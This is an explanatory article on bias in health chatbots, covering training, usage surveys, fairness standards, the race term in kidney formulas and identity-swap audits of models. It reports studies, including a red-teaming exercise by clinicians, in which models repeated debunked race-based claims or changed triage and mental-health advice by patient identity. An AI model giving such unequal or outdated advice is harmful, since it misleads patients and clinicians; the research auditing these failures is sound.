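# Bias in AI chatbots used in healthcare and medical education

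## Health chatbots and the inequalities they learn from

A health chatbot is a computer program that answers medical questions in ordinary language. Some are general products that people also use for health questions, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude. Others are built into hospital record systems or medical-school software. A chatbot is biased if it serves some groups of patients worse than others without a medical reason. Chatbots may be biased in this way because they learn medicine from text that people wrote, and the medical care recorded in that text has been unequal.

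### How a chatbot produces an answer

Today's chatbots run on large language models (LLMs), which are systems trained to continue text. Developers build an LLM in two broad stages. In the first, they supply an enormous body of writing (web pages, books, journal articles) split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each point in the text, the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training procedure then adjusts the model's internal numbers, usually billions of them, to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. The model learns to give "pain" a high probability after "the patient took morphine for her" because the text contains many similar sentences, not because anyone entered a medical rule. The procedure doesn't distinguish patterns that reflect biology from patterns that reflect prejudice, since both help predict the next token.

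After this stage alone, a model is a poor assistant and may follow a question with three more instead of answering it. In the second stage, people write examples of good answers, then compare pairs of answers and mark the better one. Developers adjust the model towards what these raters prefer. This method is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Much of a chatbot's politeness and caution comes from this second stage, including its careful handling of race and sex.

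The finished model still produces a probability for each possible token, and the chatbot picks among them at random, with likelier tokens picked more often. If the model gives ibuprofen 60% and paracetamol 40% at the point where the answer names a drug, the answer will name ibuprofen for about six of every ten people who send the identical question. Each chosen token also becomes part of the text from which the model predicts the next one, so an early choice can change the rest of the answer. Developers can set the system to take the most likely token every time, but this reduces the variation without eliminating it. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (Young and Matthews, 2026) cites earlier work by Atil and colleagues, who found that accuracy varied by up to 15% between runs of models set up this way. When a chatbot gives a Black patient and a White patient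 different advice, the difference may therefore be due entirely to chance.

### Who uses health chatbots, and for what

Public use of AI for health information has grown quickly. In a May 2026 poll, KFF (2026), a US health policy research organisation, found that 29% of American adults use AI tools for health information at least monthly, up from 17% in June 2024. In a Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 adults a month later, 34% said they ever use chatbots for at least one of eight health purposes (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026, *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*). Worldwide, more than 300 million people a week ask ChatGPT health questions, according to OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026).

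Groups that medicine has served badly are well represented among these users. The Pew survey by Kikuchi and colleagues found that 39% of Hispanic and 35% of Black adults used chatbots for health, compared with 29% of White adults. The share was highest among Asian Americans, at 56%, but that figure covers only English speakers. The Pew and KFF surveys differ on class. Pew found that use rose with income, from 28% of lower-income adults to 48% of upper-income adults, while KFF found that about three in ten adults were users at every level of income and education. Part of this difference may come from the questions, since Pew counted anyone who ever uses a chatbot for health and KFF counted monthly users.

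Most people who turn to chatbots for health information want a quick answer, but about one in five gives cost or access to care as a major reason, with larger shares among younger and poorer people, according to KFF's *1 in 3 Adults Are Turning to AI Chatbots for Health Information* (2026). OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026) reports that seven in ten health conversations in ChatGPT take place outside normal clinic hours. Some of these users will have no clinician available to catch a bad answer.

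Doctors use the same technology in their work. The American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026) collected responses from 1,692 US physicians in January and February. Of those who answered the question on use, 72% had at least one AI tool in their practice. The survey's headline figure, 81%, also includes those who weren't sure which tools their practice offered. The table compares the physicians' most relevant uses with the public's.

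| Use | Respondents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Working out what is causing symptoms | US adults (Kikuchi and colleagues) | 25% |
| Learning more about a doctor's diagnosis | US adults (Kikuchi and colleagues) | 22% |
| Deciding whether to see a doctor | US adults (Kikuchi and colleagues) | 15% |
| Summaries of research and standards of care | US physicians (American Medical Association) | 39% |
| Draft replies to patients' messages | US physicians (American Medical Association) | 19% |
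| Help with diagnosis | US physicians (American Medical Association) | 17% |

Someone who asks a chatbot whether to see a doctor is asking it to do triage, the sorting of patients by how urgently they need care. A trained nurse usually does this in a hospital, but at home the chatbot may do it alone, and the doctor may never find out. Thirty percent of the physicians thought most of their patients were probably using AI, but only 8% said most of their patients told them so.

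More than half of the US and Canadian medical schools in surveys from 2024 and 2025 supplied AI tools for education, according to *Generative AI in Academic Medicine* (2025), a summary from the Association of American Medical Colleges. Staff use them to write exams, run clinical simulations and comment on students' notes. AI is also used in medical education outside rich countries. *Experiences and Perceptions of Clinical and Graduate Medical Students Regarding AI* found that 22.5% of 400 clinical students and graduates in Syria had used AI-generated simulation cases.

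LLMs can also play the patient. In *Medical Interview Performance Using an AI-Based Standardized Patient vs a Human* (Yanagita and Uehara, 2026), 48 Japanese medical students interviewed both a text-based simulated patient running on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, and a physician acting as a patient. The students performed slightly better with the human (23.9 points against 22.7) but were about equally satisfied with both. If students accept a simulated patient this readily, the way the software portrays patients matters. Quality checks on teaching material can easily miss bias in those portrayals. The review *Generative artificial intelligence in medical education* cites evidence that ChatGPT-4, with expert oversight, can write exam questions about as good as human-written ones in relevance, clarity and the quality of the wrong options. A set of questions could meet all these criteria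 and still make every patient with a drug habit Black.

### Unequal care in the human record: the case of pain

Pain shows the underlying problem clearly because no blood test or scan measures it. Clinicians have to interpret what patients say and do, which leaves a lot of room for assumptions. In the United States, patients from racial and ethnic minorities get less treatment for pain than non-Hispanic White patients. Young and Matthews cite reviews that found this disparity after surgery and in cancer, chronic pain and emergency care, along with a meta-analysis of twenty years of studies. Emergency doctors prescribed opioids more freely after quality campaigns in the late 1990s, but White patients were still the most likely to receive them.

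The best-known attempt to explain this is a 2016 study by Hoffman and colleagues. They asked White medical students and residents (doctors in specialist training) about supposed biological differences between Black and White people. Half endorsed false beliefs, such as that Black people have thicker skin, though this count includes trainees who called only one false statement "possibly" true. The trainees who held these beliefs rated a Black patient's pain lower and made less accurate treatment recommendations. The patients were hypothetical, so the study shows a plausible mechanism but doesn't measure how much of the gap on real wards it explains.

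The evidence on sex is less consistent. In one emergency department study, men and women reported similar pain, but 60% of women received a painkiller, compared with 67% of men, and 45% received an opioid, compared with 56% of men. The women also waited longer. In another study, based on written cases of low back pain, only female clinicians leaned more towards antidepressants and mental-health referral for female patients than for male patients.

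An LLM trained on medical text won't necessarily undertreat Black patients' pain. The text contains the unequal decisions and the false beliefs, but it also contains decades of articles, including Hoffman's, that document the inequality and debunk the beliefs. Experiments are needed to show which has more influence on a given model, and their results conflict. Commercial chatbots of 2023 repeated debunked racial claims, while Young and Matthews's own audit of newer models detected no consistent racial or sex difference in pain care.

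### How bias can enter

Training text is the obvious possible source of bias in health chatbots, and there is decent evidence that models can learn bias from it. Researchers gave GPT-2 and GPT-3, two early OpenAI models, a set of pain cases called Q-Pain and found statistically significant differences in treatment between patients of different races and genders. Both models predate the use of human feedback in chatbot training, so human raters can't have introduced the differences. Young and Matthews take the result to mean that a model can learn the disparity from text, though this doesn't establish that today's chatbots have learned it.

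It is less clear how models learn these inequalities. Soetan (2026), in *A Computational Audit of Demographic Association Encoding in ClinicalBERT Language Predictions*, tested a small 2019 model that fills in missing words and was trained on notes from a single hospital. Soetan took 98 sentences from such notes, changed the patient's race and sex, and measured how probable the model made words like "refused" and "agreed". Of 32 statistically significant shifts in probability, 21 went against the pattern in the notes. For instance, "refused" was about twice as common in notes about Black patients as in notes about White patients, but the model made it less probable for a Black woman than for a White man.

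Soetan's conclusion that the model generates most of its bias internally seems too strong. The model learned from general text before it was trained on hospital notes, so the associations could have come from that text. And if the shifts were unrelated to the notes, about 16 of the 32 would go in the wrong direction by chance, which is not very far from 21. The paper is also inconsistent about the number of significant findings, which it gives as 17 in one place. A safer conclusion is that counting words in one part of the training text is a bad way to predict a model's bias.

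Gaps in medical research are a second possible source of bias, though this is an inference. If researchers enrol few patients from some group, journals have less to report about that group and an LLM has less to learn from. DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Opportunities and Risks of Generative AI through the Health Information Journey*, cite evaluations in which answers in other languages were substantially less accurate and less consistent than answers in English. This hints at a similar effect, since a shortage of training text in those languages would explain the difference, but there are other possible explanations. Showing the effect of research gaps directly would require comparing two models that differed only in the research used to train them.

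In a study outside medicine that Soetan cites, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) found that models made racist decisions based on a person's dialect alone, and that training with human feedback suppresses open bias without removing its source. A chatbot might therefore respond carefully to the word "Black" but less carefully to a name or turn of phrase that suggests that a person is Black. It is plausible, but still an inference, that raters also pass on their own prejudices when they choose between answers.

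The evidence is most direct for the prompt (all the text the model receives before it answers), because an experimenter can change one phrase and leave everything else alone. Purkayastha and colleagues added a description of the patient's demographic group to medical exam questions, and 20.3% of answers across six models changed, although some would have changed on a simple re-run. A clinician's prejudice can also affect the answer through the prompt. In a triage experiment that Young and Matthews review, even a single sentence of stigmatising language (wording that casts doubt on the patient or blames them) pushed models towards less aggressive treatment.

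Chatbots with memory store details from earlier conversations and typically add them to later prompts, so something a user mentioned about her religion or her debts in March could shape the advice she gets in June. According to OpenAI, ChatGPT can form such memories from health conversations, though not directly from connected medical records. The evidence on prompts implies that memory could produce unequal advice, but this route too is inferred, because OpenAI's description covers storage and permissions and does not compare groups of patients.

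### Four forms of bias

Whatever its source, bias can take four forms, and a chatbot may show one without the others. Its recommendations may differ, so that it suggests a different test, drug or level of urgency when only the patient's identity changes. Its accuracy may differ between demographic groups, as it did by 3 to 19 percentage points for twelve LLMs tested on FairMedQA, a set of paired medical questions. Its content may be stereotyped, as Zack and colleagues found when they had GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, write patient cases for teaching. Its tone may also differ, so that one patient gets a colder or more suspicious reply than another even though the medical advice is the same.

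## Deciding when different advice is unjustified

Before testing a chatbot for bias, an evaluator must decide which facts about a patient justify different advice. Age changes the safe dose of many drugs, and having a womb changes the list of possible causes of belly pain, but a surname should change neither. Race, homelessness and sexual orientation are harder to judge because they sometimes go along with a medically important difference but often don't. It's best to settle these questions before seeing any results, because afterwards it is too easy to find a medical excuse for an awkward difference or to label a sensible precaution as prejudice.

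### Three standards

The simplest standard is same advice for the same clinical facts. Suppose a prompt contains clinical facts *x* (symptoms, test results, medicines) and an identity, *a* or *b*. The chatbot meets the standard if, for every *x*, each possible piece of advice is equally probable under both identities:

P(advice | *x*, *a*) = P(advice | *x*, *b*)

The definition uses probabilities because a chatbot's answers vary by chance. An identity-swap test checks this standard directly by giving a model the same case repeatedly and changing only the patient's stated identity. Applying the formula requires a judgment about which facts belong in *x*, and many disputes about bias are about that judgment.

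Equal accuracy means that the chatbot gives the correct answer equally often in each patient group. Testing this requires cases that have known correct answers and reflect how people in each group actually fall ill and describe their illness. The accuracy gap is the difference between groups in the share of correct answers. *Assessing and mitigating demographic bias in large language models for diagnostic radiology* applied this standard to three text-only models. GPT-5 showed no significant racial difference in diagnostic accuracy. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash showed a total of four small significant differences, but the study made 108 such comparisons, and chance alone would produce about five.

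A fair mix of patients matters for content that a chatbot invents, such as teaching cases. A single invented patient can't violate this standard, so the evaluator generates many and compares a group's share of them with its share of real patients who have the disease. The misrepresentation is the generated share minus the real share, in percentage points. If 25% of real patients are Black and 70 of 100 generated patients are, the misrepresentation is +45 points. The result depends heavily on the reference figures. The mix of patients in Detroit differs from the mix in Denmark, and if doctors underdiagnose a disease in women, a count of diagnosed patients will understate women's share of the people who have it.

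A chatbot can give the same advice to men and women with the same symptoms and still be less accurate for one group. In an invented example, a chatbot tells everyone with chest pain to call an ambulance and everyone with only nausea and tiredness to rest. Among 100 men and 100 women having a heart attack, 90 of the men and 75 of the women have chest pain, so the chatbot correctly tells more men than women to call an ambulance.

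| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Chest pain, told to call an ambulance | 90 | 75 |
| Only nausea and tiredness, told to rest | 10 | 25 |
| Share of correct advice | 90% | 75% |

Changing "man" to "woman" in the prompt never changes this chatbot's answer, so it passes an identity-swap test. Yet it misses 25 women and only 10 men, an accuracy gap of 15 percentage points, because its rule fits the men's symptoms better. Developers could narrow the gap by making the chatbot give more weight to nausea in everyone, but this would cause more false alarms. They could also make it give more weight to nausea only in women, but that would violate the same-advice standard unless the evaluator counts sex as a clinical fact.

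### Hard cases

When a fact is in dispute, it helps to ask what the identity label stands in for and whether the chatbot could use that underlying fact instead.

A chatbot might suggest a pregnancy test before a CT scan to a 30-year-old woman but not to a 30-year-old man. The difference is justified if the woman could be pregnant, because CT uses X-rays, which could harm a fetus. The same reasoning applies to a transgender man who still has a womb, but not to a woman who has had her womb removed, or to an ultrasound scan, which uses no X-rays. The evaluator should therefore treat the possibility of pregnancy, rather than the word "female", as the clinical fact that justifies different advice.

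Sickle cell disease is an inherited disorder in which misshapen red blood cells block small vessels and cause severe pain. It is more common in people whose ancestors lived where malaria was widespread, including much of Africa and parts of India, the Middle East and the Mediterranean. If a child with unexplained anaemia and bone pain has family from Nigeria, the disease is more likely, and a chatbot is justified in ranking it higher among the possible causes. That justification ends once a blood test has settled the diagnosis, and a Black patient and a White patient with the same disease and the same pain should then get the same pain relief. Race is a crude substitute for ancestry here, since a chatbot that relies on it may overlook the disease in a Greek patient.

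An unhoused patient with pneumonia may need admission when a housed patient with identical test results could go home. The difference is justified if the unhoused patient can't be discharged safely because they have nowhere to rest or keep medicines and the hospital has no way to follow up. The same reasoning should lead to admission for a housed patient who lives alone and can't get out of bed. But homelessness doesn't justify moving a patient further back in the queue. In one experiment that Young and Matthews cite, homelessness, psychiatric history and substance use led models to reorder patients in harmful ways, while race, language and insurance status did not. An evaluator may therefore have to accept homelessness as a reason for admission but reject it as a reason for lower priority in the same answer.

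In the last of these cases, a chatbot suggests a mental health assessment to a gay man with a sprained ankle. In an experiment with 1.7 million answers about emergency patients, models recommended such assessments unusually often for some sexual and gender minorities. Gay people have higher average rates of depression, but a group average is weak evidence about this man, and a sprained ankle gives no reason to look for depression. Something particular to him could justify the suggestion, such as low mood or an injury from an assault. A policy of screening everyone could also justify it, but then a straight man with the same injury should get the same suggestion.

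### The race term in the kidney formula

Doctors judge kidney disease by the glomerular filtration rate, the volume of blood the kidneys filter per minute. Measuring it is laborious, so laboratories estimate it (eGFR) from creatinine, a waste product of muscle that builds up in the blood when the kidneys fail. The formula that became standard in 2009 has this form:

eGFR = μ × min(Scr/α, 1)^β₁ × max(Scr/α, 1)^β₂ × γ^age × δ (if female) × ε (if Black)

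Scr is the creatinine level, α is 0.7 for women and 0.9 for men, and the developers fitted the other Greek letters to patient data. For Black patients, ε was 1.159, which made their estimates 15.9% higher than those of other patients with the same age, sex and creatinine level. If a White patient's estimate was 55, a comparable Black patient's was 64, and doctors generally diagnose chronic kidney disease when the estimate stays below 60. Similarly, if a White patient's estimate was 18, a comparable Black patient's was 21. Patients in the United States can start to accumulate waiting time for a transplant at 20 or below, so the Black patient could not start until the disease was worse.

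The race term dates from a widely used formula of 1999. Its developers argued that Black people have more muscle on average, which *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation* calls a misconception without evidence. They also had a statistical reason, since the Black participants in their study had better kidney function than otherwise similar participants with the same creatinine levels. Justifying its use today would require showing that this pattern holds in Black people generally and that no direct measurement could replace the race term. The second condition is not met, because laboratories can measure cystatin C, a blood protein that depends much less on muscle. In 2021 a working group of the two main US kidney organisations recommended a refitted formula without race, as *Enhancing end-stage renal disease outcome prediction* recounts.

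The sex term stayed, although it is also based on an argument about muscle mass. The difference between men and women is large and well documented, so sex is a better proxy for muscle mass than race is, but it will still be wrong for some people.

### Why removing race doesn't settle everything

Lung function tests had a similar race adjustment. A patient blows into a machine, and software compares the volume of air with the volume expected of a healthy person. Older equations set a lower expected volume for Black patients, so a low result could look normal. In 2022 researchers developed a single equation for everyone, and the main American and European lung societies now recommend it.

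*What Medicine Taught Us About Fairness and What It Missed* (Adibi and Sadatsafavi, 2026) shows that the choice between race-free and race-specific lung-function equations depends on what the score is for. In the clinic, a given score should mean the same risk of illness or death whatever the patient's race. Fairness researchers call this property sufficiency, and the race-free equation has it. For hiring, it may matter more that scores have the same distribution in every group, a property called independence, which the old race-specific equations provided. A 1978 US workplace standard required a race adjustment to stop cotton mills from rejecting Black applicants because of their lung tests.

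If each score corresponds to the same risk in both groups, and both groups have the same spread of scores, their overall risk must be the same. So no score can have both properties when the groups' overall risks differ. This is one case of what fairness researchers call the impossibility theorem.

Removing race from an equation also doesn't remove assumptions about race. Suppose the old equations predict 4.0 litres for a White man and 3.4 for a Black man of the same age and height, and the new one predicts 3.77 for both. The prediction for the Black man has risen by 0.37 litres, which is 62% of the original 0.6-litre gap. The litres are invented, but Adibi and Sadatsafavi calculated the 62% from US survey data. In effect, the new equation treats 62% of the gap between Black and White Americans as damage from pollution, hazardous work and other social causes, and the rest as normal. The same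 researchers had earlier estimated that such damage accounts for only 26.3% of the gap.

Two medical societies have kept race in their calculators, one for chest surgery and one for fractures from weak bones. They argued that dropping it would reduce accuracy too much and harm underserved patients. Many people seem open to this reasoning. In a survey of 994 adults in 43 countries by Adibi, Sadatsafavi and colleagues, 75.3% were comfortable with race or ethnicity as a predictor in a medical calculator, and only 12.8% thought it should never play a part in clinical decisions. An evaluator can't mark every answer that mentions race as biased, because the calculator in question may still use race legitimately.

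### Debunked claims in chatbot answers

Race-based medicine means using race as a stand-in for biology without sound evidence. *Large language models propagate race-based medicine* (Omiye, Lester and colleagues, 2023) reports the best-known test of whether chatbots repeat it. Between May and August 2023, the researchers asked ChatGPT (running on GPT-3.5), GPT-4, Google's Bard and Anthropic's Claude the same nine questions, five times each. Two physicians read every answer, and a third settled disagreements.

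All four models gave some race-based answers, including on kidney function, where ChatGPT and GPT-4 sometimes defended the race term with the claim about muscle. The models gave wrong answers about lung capacity when the question mentioned a Black patient, but not when it left race out. One GPT-4 answer stated that normal lung function is 10–15% lower in Black people. All four models also described nonexistent racial differences in skin thickness. However, every model rejected the idea that White people have larger brains, and GPT-4 correctly answered in all five runs that pain threshold does not differ by race. Because the physicians chose the questions to provoke errors, the results show that these chatbots could repeat debunked claims but don't measure how often patients would have encountered them.

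Some of these claims still appeared in later tests. Pfohl, Cole-Lewis and colleagues (2024), in *A toolbox for surfacing health equity harms and biases*, gave the same nine questions to Med-PaLM 2, a medical model from Google. Its answer on lung capacity was sound, but it repeated the error about skin and recommended kidney calculators that include the race term. Only one of five physicians and one of five health equity experts flagged the skin answer as biased, which suggests that human reviewers can miss even well-known errors.

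*Red teaming ChatGPT in medicine to yield real-world insights on model behavior* (Chang, Farah and colleagues, 2025) found that the wording of a request affected whether models warned about outdated practice. Eighty clinicians, students and engineers wrote prompts designed to expose failures in models up to GPT-4o. When asked directly whether Black patients need a correction to their kidney function estimate, the models usually warned that medicine had abandoned the practice. But when asked to calculate the estimate with the old equation, which a busy doctor is more likely to do, they usually complied without a warning.

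Han, Kim and colleagues (2026) report the most precise retest in *Surrogate modeling for interpreting black-box LLMs in medical predictions*. They generated 20,000 imaginary patients with random ages, creatinine levels, sexes and races, and asked three models to estimate each patient's kidney function. They then fitted the standard formula to the answers to find the value of ε that each model had implicitly used.

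| | Multiplier for Black patients (ε) |
|---|---|
| 2009 formula | 1.159 |
| GPT-4 | 1.153 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.227 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1.008 |

GPT-4's figure is so close to the 2009 value that it probably learned it from medical text. Claude's adjustment was larger than the one doctors had abandoned, and Gemini's was almost zero. All three models also adjusted lung function by race, but some adjustments were small. GPT-4 estimated lung capacity to be 0.16 litres lower in Black women than in White women, but only 0.01 litres lower in Black men than in White men.

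The general inaccuracy of these estimates may matter as much to a patient as the racial difference. GPT-4's estimates averaged 111.7 across all the imaginary patients, while the 2021 formula's averaged 92.7. Chatbots of that generation are too inaccurate to be relied on for this calculation unaided.

Han and colleagues published in 2026 but tested models from 2023 and 2024. The newest model in the study by Chang and colleagues, GPT-4o, is also from 2024. These retests show that chatbots released after the first wave still repeated debunked claims. It is unclear whether the leading systems of December 2026 still do.

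### Who decides what is relevant

*Gender Bias in Large Language Models for Healthcare* (Liu, Ke and colleagues, 2025) gives developers a reason for caution about letting a model decide whether a patient's identity matters in a given case. Six models answered 117 diagnostic puzzles from the *New England Journal of Medicine* in the assigned role of a female doctor, a male doctor, or a doctor of unspecified gender. Each model chose a diagnosis and stated whether the patient's gender was relevant to it. In response to a separate prompt, it stated whether the patient's gender was necessary for the diagnosis.

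The doctor's gender shouldn't affect the diagnosis or the judgement of whether the patient's gender is relevant. It hardly affected the diagnoses. In more than 90% of cases, each model's diagnosis was either right under all three roles or wrong under all three. Judgements of relevance were less stable in some models. GPT-4.1 gave the same verdict under all three roles in over 90% of cases, but Gemini 2.5 Pro did so in only 81% and Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, in 59%. Llama called the patient's gender relevant more often when it played a male doctor.

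Some answers were also illogical. When the doctor had no assigned gender, GPT-4.1 rated the patient's gender as relevant in 20% of infectious disease cases and necessary in 40%, even though anything necessary must also be relevant. These percentages rest on few cases, since the 117 puzzles covered eight specialties. Random variation probably also explains some of the instability, because the consistency rates don't account for it. Liu and colleagues didn't check which verdicts were medically right, so their study shows that the models judged the relevance of gender unreliably, but not whether they overrate or underrate it.

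Human judges also disagree about when advice should differ. Pfohl and colleagues showed raters pairs of questions that differed in the patient's identity or circumstances. Raters first said whether the ideal answers should differ, then assessed Med-PaLM 2's actual answers for bias. Health equity experts were more likely than physicians to think that the ideal answers should differ. They also found bias in more of the human-written pairs (18.3% against 12.7%), though the uncertainty ranges overlap. Asking about the ideal answers first is good practice because raters have to commit to a view before they judge the model. The result may still depend on who the raters are, so evaluators should include both kinds of expert and publish the raters' decisions about the ideal answers with the findings.

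### Why extra care can also harm

More tests, referrals and admissions can harm the group that receives them. Suppose a scan shows something suspicious in 5% of healthy people, and one in 1,000 people with a certain complaint has the disease it is meant to detect. Scanning all 1,000 produces about 50 false alarms for at most one true finding. If a chatbot recommends this scan more readily to wealthy patients, they will also get most of the false alarms, with the worry and further procedures that follow. An unnecessary hospital stay exposes a patient to infection and, in some countries, a large bill. An unnecessary psychiatric referral stays in the patient's record, and psychiatric history is one of the details that led models to reorder patients harmfully in the experiment that Young and Matthews cite.

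A single score can both help and harm the same group. A lung function equation that leaves out race gives Black patients lower scores. This may speed up diagnosis and, according to a study described in *Clinical Algorithms and the Legacy of Race-Based Correction*, improve access to lung transplants. The lower score can also make it harder for a patient to get lung cancer surgery or a job as a firefighter. For kidney function, the worry was that lower estimates from race-free equations would limit Black patients' access to diabetes drugs or lead to smaller doses. *Impact of Removing Race Coefficient from Glomerular Filtration Rate Estimation Equations* examined this with data from 300 Black patients and 10,000 simulated ones, and found a minimal effect.

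An evaluator therefore needs a clinically correct answer for each case and has to count errors in both directions. In triage, that means recording under-triage and over-triage separately for each group, because the two can cancel out in an average. If a chatbot rates the urgency of ten in a hundred Black patients too low and another ten too high, the average for Black patients may match the average for White patients, even if it rated every White patient correctly.

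## Testing whether a patient's stated identity changes the advice

Identity-swap tests change only the patient's stated identity. They need no real patients and cost little, so researchers have run them on a very large scale. The largest effect they have found is that models from 2024 suggested psychological assessments far more often for some groups than for others. A patient's stated race has had less effect on the urgency of the advice, and some tests have detected no such effect.

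### How to run the test

Testers start by choosing cases in which the identities under test shouldn't affect the advice. For *Socio-Demographic Biases in Medical Decision-Making by Large Language Models*, Omar, Soffer and colleagues (2024) had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write 500 short emergency department cases that matched the usual mix of ages and complaints in American hospitals. Two physicians checked 200 of the cases, and fewer than 5% needed changes. The researchers excluded Claude 3.5 Sonnet from the test because it had written the cases. Testers can also use real records. For *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage*, Aljohani, Ho and colleagues (2026) used 352 records of children's emergency visits, along with 245 cases in the style of a triage handbook.

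The number of cases limits how small a difference the test can detect. Omar and colleagues planned their test to have a good chance of detecting a difference about as large as the one between 50% and 60%. Detecting a difference of one or two percentage points requires far more answers.

Next, the tester writes a version of each case that gives no identity, such as "a 45-year-old patient with lower back pain after lifting a heavy box". The tester then makes copies that each add one label, changing "patient" to "unhoused patient" or "bisexual patient". Aljohani and colleagues instead added a line of context at the end of the case, for example that the patient was uninsured or needed an interpreter. The symptoms, vital signs and examination findings stay the same in every version.

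Adding one identity label at a time can miss effects that appear only in combination. *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care*, a study of three Chinese models, varied five patient characteristics together: sex, ethnicity (Han or minority), education, income and health insurance. Each characteristic had two values, so every case had 32 versions. This design lets researchers check whether lacking insurance matters more for a poor patient than for a rich one. The 19 cases involved complaints such as chest pain, headache and cough, which have little connection with a patient's social background.

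The questions must be identical for every version and easy to score. Omar and colleagues asked four:

- Is the case urgent?
- Does the patient need no tests, basic tests, simple imaging such as an X-ray, or advanced imaging such as a CT scan?
- Should the patient go home, stay for observation, enter a ward or enter intensive care?
- Does the patient need a mental health assessment?

Fixed options make scoring simple, but they remove the hedging and follow-up questions that a real user might get. The Chinese study allowed freer answers by asking each model for ten likely diagnoses, a list of dangerous diagnoses not to miss, and the next steps in testing and treatment.

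To score the answers, the tester compares each labelled version with the unlabelled version of the same case. Aljohani and colleagues used the Emergency Severity Index, a five-level triage scale common in American hospitals, on which 1 is the most urgent level. For each case they calculated:

shift = level with the label − level without the label

A positive shift means the label made the model rate the case as less urgent. Suppose a model rates ten cases twice, first without a label and then with "uninsured" added. The second rating is one level less urgent in two cases and one level more urgent in another. The flip rate is 30%, but the average shift is only +0.1 levels because the changes partly cancel out.

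Testers should also run each prompt several times, because some answers will change even when the prompt doesn't. The Chinese study ran every prompt 25 times, producing 45,600 answers in total. Omar and colleagues ran each prompt once and listed this as a limitation. A test with many labels and questions also needs a correction for the number of comparisons.

### Choosing the reference patient

Using a patient with no stated identity as the reference can mislead, because a majority-group label can also change the advice. Omar and colleagues describe five cases, including the man or woman with back pain from lifting a box, in which at least five of their nine models started recommending a mental health assessment once certain labels were added. These labels included "gay/lesbian", "bisexual" and "transgender", but "heterosexual" also had this effect in four of the five cases.

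A likely explanation is that case notes about back pain rarely mention sexual orientation, so a model may take any mention of it as a hint that the patient's sexuality or state of mind is relevant. A test that compares gay patients only with an unlabelled patient can't separate this effect from the effect of being gay, but a comparison with patients labelled heterosexual can. Across all cases, Omar and colleagues still found assessments to be about 32% more frequent for LGBTQIA+ patients than for heterosexual patients or the unlabelled reference patient, so the unusual mention of sexuality doesn't explain the whole difference.

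A test that compares a prompt saying "Black man" with one saying "man" can't separate the effect of mentioning race from the effect of the patient being Black. An evaluator should therefore include both an unlabelled patient and one labelled as a member of the majority racial group.

### Nine models and 1,000 emergency cases

Omar and colleagues first posted their work as a preprint, a paper released before peer review, then published an expanded version in *Nature Medicine* in April 2025. The published study tested nine models on 1,000 emergency cases, each with 32 patient backgrounds, and collected more than 1.7 million answers, according to *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* (2025) from Mount Sinai, the researchers' own institution.

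According to UCSF's summary, *Study Finds AI Medical Tools Show Bias*, the models were more likely to recommend urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessments for patients labelled Black, unhoused or LGBTQIA+ than for others. But they recommended CT and MRI scans more often for high-income patients and were more likely to advise no further testing for low-income ones. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* adds that these patterns appeared in all nine models and remained after correction for the number of statistical tests.

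Like the income result, the extra care offered to the other groups could be harmful. Clinical need didn't explain it, and unnecessary admissions and procedures carry risks. Mount Sinai's account says that the models changed their decisions "occasionally". Having 1.7 million answers helped the researchers measure differences precisely, but that total doesn't indicate how large the differences were.

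The study's most quoted result is that models recommended mental health assessments six to seven times as often for some LGBTQIA+ groups. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* compares them with "other groups" but doesn't name those groups. They could be heterosexual patients, patients whose identity wasn't stated, or everyone else. A comparison with how often doctors thought an assessment was necessary would be a different claim. If doctors would assess 5% of patients and a model recommends assessment for 30% of gay patients, the multiple is six, even if the model also recommends it for 25% of straight patients. The figure shouldn't be quoted as a gap between gay and straight patients unless the comparison is clear.

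### Large differences in mental health, small ones in urgency

The 2024 preprint shows more clearly how much the size of the effect depended on the question. It covers the smaller first version of the experiment, which used 500 cases, 23 identity labels and an unlabelled reference patient. GPT-4o and eight open models of various sizes answered four questions about each version of each case, giving 432,000 answers in total.

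For each model and question, the researchers converted answers to a scale from 0 to 1 and measured how far each group's average was from the reference patient's. They averaged these distances across groups, ignoring direction, to get a bias score.

| Question | Lowest bias score | Highest bias score |
|---|---|---|
| Urgency | 0.7% (Llama 3.1 8B) | 2.3% (GPT-4o) |
| Further testing | 0.3% (Gemma 2 9B) | 1.2% (Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2 72B) |
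| Place of treatment | 1.0% (Gemma 2 27B) | 2.4% (Phi 3.5 mini) |
| Mental health assessment | 2.2% (Gemma 2 9B) | 25.0% (Qwen 2 72B) |

The score ignores direction, so chance differences can't cancel out, and even an unbiased model would score slightly above zero. Some of the small scores for urgency and testing may therefore be noise, but most of the mental health scores are too large to be explained by chance.

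Across all nine models together, patients' stated identity again changed mental health recommendations more than urgency ratings. Black, Native American, unhoused and transgender patients had urgency scores 0.015 to 0.018 higher than the reference patient, equivalent to 15 to 18 more urgent ratings per 1,000 patients. Gay, bisexual, transgender and unhoused patients received 25 to 322 more mental health recommendations per 1,000. When the researchers analysed each model separately, only two showed significant differences in urgency, while all nine did in mental health recommendations.

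Admission was in between, with significant differences in seven models. The largest was in Phi 3.5 mini, which scored unhoused patients 13.6% higher than the reference patient. Some of this could be sensible, since a hospital may have good reason to admit someone with nowhere to recover. But the models also recommended admission more often for transgender patients, which the same argument can't justify.

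The mental health recommendations are harder to defend. In one of the five example cases, a 70-year-old had severe chest pain spreading to the back, which can mean a torn aorta. Most of the models added a mental health assessment when the patient had a label such as gay, Black or unhoused. Two physicians reviewed the cases in which most models had changed their answer this way and found no clinical reason for an assessment. However, Phi 3.5 mini recommended assessments slightly less often for Arab and Asian patients than for the reference patient.

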